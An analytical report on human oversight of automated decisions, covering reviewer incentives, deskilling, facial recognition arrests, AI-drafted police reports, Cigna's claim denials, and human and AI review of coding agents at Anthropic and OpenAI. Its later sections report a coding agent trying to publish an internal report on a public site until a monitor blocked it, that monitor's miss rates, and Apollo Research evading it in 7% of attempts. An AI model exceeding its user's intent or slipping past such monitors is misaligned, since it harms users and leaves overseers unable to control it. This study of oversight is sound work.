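Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises theoretical work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who expect keeping reviewers vigilant to cost more as AI becomes more reliable. In the invented benefits office, for example, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each decision finds an error about every 140 minutes if 5% of decisions are wrong, but only about every 23 hours if 0.5% are. At the lower error rate, a bonus for each error found would have to be ten times as large to pay for the same effort,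 and it would also tempt reviewers to report errors that weren't there.

### Whether oversight makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the abilities a reviewer needs. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who checked AI output.

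*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The clinics also became busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have missed more growths because they were rushed. The study cannot separate loss of skill from heavier workload.

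Short experiments also find that people do worse unaided after using AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes one in which people solved fewer problems on their own after using AI, though those who had asked only for hints did as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the people who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start. In *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, Cramer reports an MIT study closer to review work, in which people who relied on AI to identify fake news became worse at identifying it on their own.

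These studies give reason to worry that reviewers who approve AI output without checking it will lose skill, because they get no practice. The studies are much weaker evidence about reviewers who check properly. A doctor who examines each image before looking at the AI's answer still does the task many times a day. The evidence therefore supports regular unaided practice more strongly than the claim that oversight itself erodes skill.

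Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approvals could also change how the AI behaves. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries. Those summaries would make errors harder to notice and could lead to even more careless approvals. The paper does not test this possibility.

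### When lighter checking makes sense

Reviewers often have good reasons to check less. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more when a task was important and less when they were short of time, uninterested or confident in the system. Several regarded this as sensible delegation. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks felt unimportant, so some of the missed defects may reflect a reasonable decision to put less effort into a laboratory exercise. The fact-checkers who overrode a very confident AI would have done better to accept its answer.

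A check is worth making if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. With an error rate *p*, a chance *d* that the check catches an error, a harm *H* from each missed error and a cost *c* for the check, this means

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

At a 0.5% error rate, the hypothetical office spends 23 hours of staff time for each error its reviewer finds. That would be wasteful if the error were a misspelt address, but probably not if it left a family without income for three months. Lighter checking no longer makes sense once the left side of the formula exceeds the right, and reviewers can easily miss when that happens.

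They may not know *p*. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they should look harder. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed realised they had been careless only after a visible failure, such as a reference to an article that did not exist. People get no such warning from errors that nobody discovers. Errors can also be common in one group of cases even when the average error rate is low. If 10% of decisions about applicants with irregular income are wrong, the office's reviewer would find one error for every 70 minutes spent checking that group, even if the system is nearly perfect elsewhere.

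Reviewers may also underestimate *H* because the harm falls on someone else. A programmer who accepts bad code for a personal project will have to fix it, but a benefits officer who approves a wrong refusal may never learn of the mistake. Checking less is easiest to defend when the reviewer or the organisation suffers the consequences of mistakes and learns of them soon.

### Short sessions, volunteers and frequent errors

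Most of these experiments are short. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which varied how people were rewarded, gave participants five minutes to classify up to 30 images with AI advice. Boredom, habit and loss of skill can take months to develop, so one session may show reviewers at their most attentive. Participants also know that researchers are watching. One programmer who failed a task in the first round of *Looks Fine to Me* suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the second. But volunteers have less reason to be careful than a professional who could lose a licence or harm a patient, so it is unclear whether reviewers at work would catch more errors or fewer.

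The errors are also far more common than a reviewer of a good current system would normally see. The coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* produced defective code in four of every six tasks. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether students accept AI writing suggestions less readily when they have to justify each decision, and four of its eight suggestions were flawed. Researchers use such high error rates because studying rarer errors would take too long. At a rate of 0.5%, a participant would have to review about 400 outputs to see two errors, which would take 40 hours at six minutes each.

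## Human review of deployed AI in policing and health insurance

Police officers and insurers' doctors routinely check the output of automated tools that their employers have used for years. Rules require a person to examine the result before it counts against anyone. Most of the evidence on compliance with those rules comes from journalists, campaigners and lawsuits. It concerns real decisions with serious consequences, but it seldom includes the reviewers' workloads.

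### Facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces, such as mugshots, and lists the closest matches. Many American police departments bar officers from arresting anyone on a match alone. Officers are supposed to treat the match as a lead and review it by looking for other evidence that the person committed the crime.

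In January 2025, The Washington Post published the main findings of its investigation into police practice. According to the summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, at least 15 departments in 12 states arrested people after an AI match without any independent evidence against them, most in violation of their own policies.

The Post described eight people whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. According to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), police did not check alibis in six of the cases and did not collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In one case, DNA and fingerprints pointed to somebody else. Chris Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested, spent 16 months in detention.

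Police often "confirmed" a match by comparing the two faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo lineup. These checks largely repeat the software's comparison, so in the terms of Ghanem's formula, they tend to fail on the same cases as the software. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the culprit to fool an officer. If a detective already suspects someone because of a licence plate, such a close resemblance is strong evidence, since it would rarely happen by chance. But a database of ten million faces will contain about ten such people, and the software is built to find them. If the culprit is not in the database, the software will probably rank one of those ten first, and an officer who compares the photos will probably accept the match.

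Seven of the eight people were Black. Lazzaro cites a 2019 study in which NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms and found them up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. Software has improved since then, but a rule that requires other evidence matters most for the people the software misidentifies most often.

### One tip and three police departments

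The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post story reprinted in April 2026, describes an arrest that had only recently come to light. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail in 2021 on charges of bank fraud in Maryland, a state she said she had never visited. A bank investigator had posted surveillance photos of the suspect on CrimeDex, an online network where police and corporate investigators share tips. Someone on the network used facial recognition software and suggested Williams. The investigator gave her name to police in Montgomery County and, about a week later, to police in two nearby counties.

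All three departments compared photos of Williams with photos of the woman in the bank, and then charged her. Two also cited her earlier convictions for writing bad cheques. None of them recorded any attempt to find out where she had been at the time or whether she had any connection to Maryland. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, looked at the photos for the Post and saw clear differences in the women's noses, eyes and moles. Prosecutors in the three counties dropped the charges one after another, which lengthened her time in jail. (The story gives conflicting dates for the fraud, which makes it hard to compare her alibi with the crime.)

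Police told the Post that they corroborate outside tips before seeking charges, and that a District Court commissioner then reviews every charge for probable cause. But the Montgomery County detective did not mention facial recognition in the application, and the commissioner, like a Utah judge with a warrant affidavit, could assess only what the officer had written. Prosecutors do not have to tell defendants that software identified them, so defence lawyers often do not know there is a match to question.

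Similar arrests have continued. In 2025 a Tennessee woman spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud. The case against her was also dismissed. Fargo police said they had taken further investigative steps "independent of AI" before seeking charges.

Since 2024, Maryland law has prohibited arrests based only on facial recognition. Such a rule may achieve little if an officer's own comparison of the photos counts as additional evidence. The officers who charged Williams could have cited such a comparison, and two of the departments could also have cited her record.

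### Workload or trust in the software

Some officers trusted the software too much. They described uncorroborated results as a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit. Skipping the follow-up also benefited them, because an early arrest saves a detective hours of work and the suspect bears most of the harm from a mistake.

But trust in software does not easily explain the Williams case. The bank investigator did not tell police in Prince George's and Anne Arundel counties that facial recognition was involved. Those police accepted the investigator's word and their own impression of the photos, and they made the same mistake as the Montgomery County police, who did know.

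There is even less evidence about workload. The published accounts omit the detectives' caseloads, so nobody can tell whether those who did not check an alibi were busier than those who did. More than a year passed between the tip about Williams and her arrest, enough time for a few phone calls, but a detective with many open cases might have spent very little of that year on hers.

The evidence therefore does not clearly point to either cause. Detectives who think they have found the culprit may stop looking, whether the name came from a computer, a colleague or a witness. Researchers could investigate this by comparing how often the same detectives check alibis after a software match and after an ordinary tip, in busy and quiet months. Few departments keep the necessary records of facial recognition use.

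### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a program that uses a variant of ChatGPT to write police reports from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. It does not use the video, so the draft can miss anything that nobody said aloud. Bracketed placeholders prompt the officer to add such details, but the officer can delete the placeholders instead.

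The officer reviews the draft themselves. They should correct mistakes, then sign an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made it consistent with their recollection. They can then paste the text into the department's report, and the draft disappears when they close the window.

An officer who was at the scene is in some ways an ideal reviewer, because they know things the recording does not contain. But they read the AI's account before writing their own, and that order weakened checking in the simulated welfare office. They may also have little reason to correct a mistake that makes their conduct look better.

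The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One in July 2025, based on Axon's manuals and public records from police departments. The software's logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer changed. EFF found that a police chief would have no good way to check whether officers were approving drafts unread, though it did not find that they were. Officers also used a bug at least three times to get around features meant to stop them from submitting a report without reading it. Axon disclosed the bug to the police department in Frederick, Colorado.

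As a useful but optional safeguard, departments could require each report to include a sentence saying that Draft One had helped write it. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required this, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce a list of its AI-drafted reports. Axon had better information than its customers because it tracked the use of Draft One internally, and it was able to export the data for Frederick when a journalist asked.

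### Why the deleted draft matters

At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices. Another Axon manager said that an officer who types a report in a word processor does not have to save every version either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors.

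Axon's comparison is reasonable for officers' own drafts. But nobody can calculate the catch rate without the AI's draft. Suppose an auditor compares 100 finished reports with the camera recordings and finds five errors that came from the AI. If the drafts contained 50 errors, the officers caught 90% of them. If the drafts contained only six, the officers caught one, or about 17%. The finished reports would look equally good in both cases, but the officers in the second case would offer little protection if the software got worse.

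A department can still audit finished reports against the recordings to learn how many mistakes reach prosecutors, but it could not tell whether the AI or the officer introduced a particular mistake. EFF worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report could blame the AI, and that nobody could easily prove otherwise.

Axon markets Draft One as a way to reduce paperwork. EFF describes the evidence as mixed, with some agencies reporting no real savings and others reporting large ones. In 2024, the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues reported that the tool did not make report writing faster in a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire.

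An officer who signs a report after only a glance will save the most time, so a large time saving is not necessarily a good sign. A department that measures time saved should also compare a sample of reports with the recordings.

Utah and California passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, according to a summary EFF published that December. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI helped to write, and officers must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure and makes departments keep the first draft. As EFF described the bill in July, departments would have to keep that draft for as long as the final report. EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply.

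The California law will probably do more than Utah's to reveal nominal review, because a saved draft lets a judge, a defence lawyer or an auditor see what the officer changed. An officer can sign Utah's certificate without reading the report, as with the sign-off already built into Draft One. If officers in a department almost never changed the drafts, the department would have good reason to check a sample.

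Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with help from AI, though they said they hoped the technology would become reliable enough to use.

### How Cigna's doctors signed off on denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had made this step much quicker by having doctors reject claims they had not read.

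Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each one. The system automatically approves payment for claims whose codes match the list and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

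Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, the denials would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for two months.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At the average speed, this would have taken about 40 hours. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for those two months, there would have been only about 10 seconds for each claim. A more conscientious doctor could not have reviewed that many claims properly either. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

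### Why a full review did not pay

Cigna's PxDx system is the clearest example here of cost shaping a review step. Normally, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it before Cigna refused to pay. This process could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many routine tests. Alan Muney, whose team developed PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay claims for such tests than to review them.

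In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Company officials estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a nurse and a doctor had reviewed each claim, at a cost of $200, Cigna would have lost money on the denials. Cigna added the test.

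Muney said reviewing each denial by hand would have been an "administrative hassle" and required many more medical directors. By that account, Cigna's managers chose a minimal review when they designed the process, unlike the gradual drift Rasmussen described, in which people cut corners until a check stops working. A former executive who helped to conceive the programme said colleagues had worried it might fall into a legal grey area, and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

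Muney also argued that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers do not pay for unnecessary care. This is a serious argument, since unnecessary tests raise premiums. But it depends on the system's list being right about the individual patient, which is what a doctor's review should check.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna disputes much of this account. In a press statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. In a separate fact sheet, it said that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Cigna also said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, as the trade publication Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with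 factual errors'*.

The company gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx set out their positions.

| Question | Former employees and internal documents, as ProPublica reported them | Cigna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the doctors look at? | No patient records | The procedure, the diagnosis code, Cigna's coverage policy and other basic information on the claim |
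| How long did they take? | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | The figure is inaccurate |
| What was PxDx for? | Refusing claims that Cigna used to pay, at low cost | Paying valid claims faster and identifying those that the plan does not cover |
| Who bore the cost of a denial? | Patients, who often paid the bill instead of appealing | Usually not the patient, because doctors and clinics in Cigna's network should not bill for it |

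The accounts differ mainly on whether a doctor who compares the codes on a claim with a written policy has reviewed the claim. Cigna does not say in the filing that its doctors opened patients' medical records, and it does not give another figure for the time they took.

A computer can compare codes more reliably than a tired person can, so a doctor who only compares codes adds little except a signature. A doctor adds more by noticing when a patient has a good reason for a test, even though the policy doesn't list that reason, and this usually requires reading the medical record. The 94% figure describes claims that the system paid without involving a doctor, so it doesn't measure how many of the denials were correct.

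ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's decision suggests that more time alone would not have corrected every mistake, because a reviewer can consider a case individually and still apply the policy too rigidly.

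Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate was accurate, nobody looked again at about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it made sense for an insurer to "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal".

### Why a code-matching program bears on AI

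PxDx is a rule-matching program and does not learn from data. Cigna says it uses no artificial intelligence, and in its formal answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025) the company denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". Most computer scientists would call any fixed procedure for matching codes an algorithm, but the company is right that PxDx is much simpler than a language model.

The example is still relevant because the weakness was in the human review. A doctor who signs 50 denials in a few seconds cannot check them for mistakes, whether a list of codes or a neural network produced them. The financial incentive is also the same, since any tool that generates denials cheaply makes a doctor's review look expensive by comparison.

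AI would weaken Cigna's best argument for fast review. The company says its medical directors can work quickly because they rely on coverage policies that experts based on scientific research. Someone can examine a list of such policies once, correct it, and know what the program will do with every later claim. A model trained on millions of past claims may have no comparable list, so careful design is a poorer substitute for checking individual decisions.

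ProPublica has reported that EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that other insurers also hire, uses an algorithm "backed by artificial intelligence" that the company can adjust to produce more denials.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica article. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would violate the law, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

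The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied, because medical directors were the people using PxDx. Drozd rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even under the standard of review most generous to Cigna.

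California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that, if the plaintiffs were right about the 1.2 seconds, the doctors could not even have overseen the algorithm, let alone made the decisions themselves.

Cigna won on other points. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the system had not handled their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. Cigna says it sends a separate letter after every PxDx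 denial, but these patients evidently could not tell what kind of review they had received.

The case was still far from a verdict in late 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients as a class and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court's existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

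### What case reports leave out

Like the disaster reports Rasmussen used, these accounts leave out cases that went well, such as when a detective checks an alibi and drops a false match. There is also no count of all facial recognition searches that led to an arrest, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the Post's eight wrongful arrests.

The known cases may also be a small part of the total. Van Terheyden, a physician, could argue about the medical evidence, and he persisted after losing his first appeal. Williams did not learn for years that facial recognition had led police to her. Other people may have paid a bill or accepted a plea without learning that software was involved.

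A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, shows how easily people can misread an error rate based only on appealed denials. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, responds to social media posts that said the company was denying care with an AI that had a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and refers to denials that patients got reversed on appeal. If patients appeal 5% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, at least 4.5% of all denials were wrong. The true share could be as high as 99.5%, because nobody has re-examined the other 95%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest may well be lower than 90%.

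Staffing records are the most important missing evidence about workload. Only the Cigna documents give the number of decisions per reviewer, and they do not show what other work the medical directors had or how many of their denials were wrong. The accounts of facial recognition and Draft One contain no comparable figures. They can show that police skipped a check or could not prove they had done one, but not whether a lighter caseload would have made a difference.

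## Human review inside AI companies

AI companies have records that police departments and insurers seldom keep. Their software logs who approved a change, how long an AI agent waited for an answer and when a person stepped in. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures from these logs, often while promoting a product or a way of working. The figures cover staff who read code and customers who answer agents' requests for permission. There is less data on the contractors who rate models' answers and the teams that test a model before release.

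### Code review at Anthropic

Before an engineer's change is added to a company's shared code, a colleague normally reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck.

Hiring helps less at an AI company than it would in a court, because the engineers who review the code also submit it. If every engineer submits three times as much code, each has three times as much to review, however many engineers the company employs.

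Before Anthropic added an AI reviewer, 16% of code changes received substantive comments. Engineers may have read the other 84% carefully too, since many changes are short and correct and give a reviewer nothing to comment on. Anthropic's announcement also gives no figure for a year earlier, when engineers had a third as much code to read. A fall from, say, 40% to 16% as output tripled would suggest that volume was the cause, while a steady 16% would point to habit.

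With the AI reviewer, 54% of changes receive substantive comments. Assuming the changes are similar to earlier ones, at least 38 in every 100 now get a comment they would not have had before. If most of those comments are worth making, human reviewers had been failing to comment on many changes that warranted it. But the 54% combines comments from people and from the tool, so it might be the same even if engineers had stopped commenting altogether.

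When an engineer submits a change, the tool starts several AI agents. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The engineer then gets a summary and notes on particular lines. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and larger changes get more agents. The tool found problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. It cannot approve a change, so a person still has to.

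Engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although an engineer who accepts a finding without checking it won't mark it as incorrect. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, comes closer to reporting a catch rate. The company tested its AI reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. All of those bugs had reached users, so catching a third would have been a real improvement, though the AI reviewer would still have missed the rest.

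This test is better evidence for using the AI reviewer alongside people than for replacing them with it. It covered only bugs that people had missed, so it does not measure how often the AI would miss bugs that people catch. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. A Claude reviewer may do worse on code written by Claude, since both are likely to fail on the same tasks.

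Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the review tool to other companies for an average of $15 to $25 per review, and it also sells the models that write much of the code. The same money would pay an engineer who costs $100 an hour to review the change for 9 to 15 minutes. The tool is therefore not much cheaper than a quick human review, but it has the advantage of leaving the engineer free for other work.

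*When AI builds itself* calls human code review "a new bottleneck" and expects that once AI writes code as well as engineers do, they will stop writing it and only review. One employee had already gone about five months without writing any code. If reviewing takes the same skill as writing, as *HAIF* argues, Anthropic will need another way for its engineers to keep that skill.

### An OpenAI product that people need not review

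*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that made human review optional. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line of an internal product. Three engineers, later seven, directed it and merged about 1,500 changes in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The result was roughly a million lines of code, or more than 600 per change. To read everything their agents produced, each engineer would have had to read over 2,000 lines a day.

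The agent reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until those agents had no more objections. It often merged the change itself. It was supposed to call on a person only when a decision needed human judgement. Because the agent had to recognise those decisions itself, it would not ask for help when it was confidently wrong.

Lopopolo justifies this approach by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read. He says it would be irresponsible at low volume. High volume explains why waiting would hold up so much work, but corrections were easy because the team was building an early version of a product, with hundreds of internal users and a small group of outside testers. If an agent leaked customers' data, merging another change would not undo the leak.

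The team replaced much of the human review with automatic checks. Software enforced strict rules about how parts of the program could depend on each other, and agents could run the product, reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for.

Some of the human work came later, as cleanup. Codex copied weak patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences down as rules, and background agents now search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows whether a codebase like this will stay coherent over several years, and that other teams should not expect the same results without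 similar preparation. He does not report how many bugs reached users.

OpenAI's team was at least open about the change, so a colleague who uses the product can find out that perhaps nobody has read its code. At Anthropic, a person still approves each change. This protects better if the engineer reads the code, but the engineer may have only glanced at the AI reviewer's summary, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two.

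### Requests for permission

An agent working on someone's computer can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or edited a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

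Like the 98% approval rate for warrants in Utah, these figures could mean that users weren't reading or that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex. It points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they are willing to refuse. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Only 13.6% of them refused a plainly dangerous command, though they were not working on their own projects.

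Many users no longer receive the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises, compared people with different amounts of experience:

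| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% (after about 750 sessions) |
| Work steps that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Taken alone, the first row could suggest that people grow tired of approval requests and turn them off.

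The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, since people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others came because the agent was slow or stuck, or because the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of its steps. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

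Watching is also a weaker safeguard than approving when an action is quick and permanent, because a person may notice a deletion only after the files are gone. It is weaker for long tasks too, because few people will watch a screen the whole time. The median step took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes. To find out which reading is right, Anthropic could check whether experienced users interrupt more often in sessions where the agent is making a mistake than in other sessions.

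### An AI that approves the actions of another AI

Anthropic has since given most of this work to a second AI model. In "auto mode", the model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's project. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

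Anthropic's staff also use auto mode by default. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the employee for instructions.

In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Attackers can look for the weaknesses in automated checks like this, and the safety company Apollo Research still got past a strengthened version in 7% of its attempts.

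Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with many people approving actions without reading them. But users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

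The results make a good case for auto mode over no check at all, or over a user who clicks "approve" without looking, but they are less relevant to a user who reads every request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a user, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Yet the new default applies to everyone who hasn't chosen a different setting, including careful users. Anthropic also gains from the change, because business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

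### How much staff time goes into supervising agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent account of what supervision demands of the company's staff. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour of employee work. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

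Anthropic's figures for the growth of its code use different measures and starting points, so they can't be combined into one trend. But they all show output growing much faster than anyone's reading speed.

| Published | Measure | Growth | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Code output per engineer | 3 times | A year earlier |
| June 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
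| October 2026 | Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer | 5.1 times | December 2025 |

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Its share of work rose from 10% to 22%. If that means working time, employees spend about nine hours of a 40-hour week on meta-work, but a non-technical employee would need 20 hours to read everything. Staff must therefore be choosing what to review. This can work well, as targeted review did in the invented benefits office, if their tools show them the right things to check.

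The Korean summary also reports that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person, whereas *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for human input. Neither figure shows that people spent that time reviewing, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch, in a meeting or answering another agent. The median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

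Reviewers may still hurry when several agents sit idle, since the quickest way to get an agent working again is to approve its request. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer. A company that treats the wait as waste puts pressure on its reviewers for a gain it may not have measured.

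So far, quality does not seem to have collapsed. The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code at the same rate as code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Engineers can also reverse only the mistakes they notice. And if they commit 5.1 times as much code and later reverse the same share of it, they have 5.1 times as many mistakes to reverse.

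### Three minutes to rate an answer

AI companies also pay people to rate their models' answers, and use the ratings to improve the models. Raters don't normally stop a bad answer from reaching a particular user, but a careless rating may teach the model to give the same kind of bad answer to everyone.

In 2023, contract workers for Google told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one kind of task, they received a user's question, an answer from Google's chatbot Bard, and some sentences with their sources. Google warned them in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add to it. At an ordinary speed, a person reads about 700 words in three minutes, so reading a long answer and one source could easily take the whole three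 minutes and leave no time to compare them.

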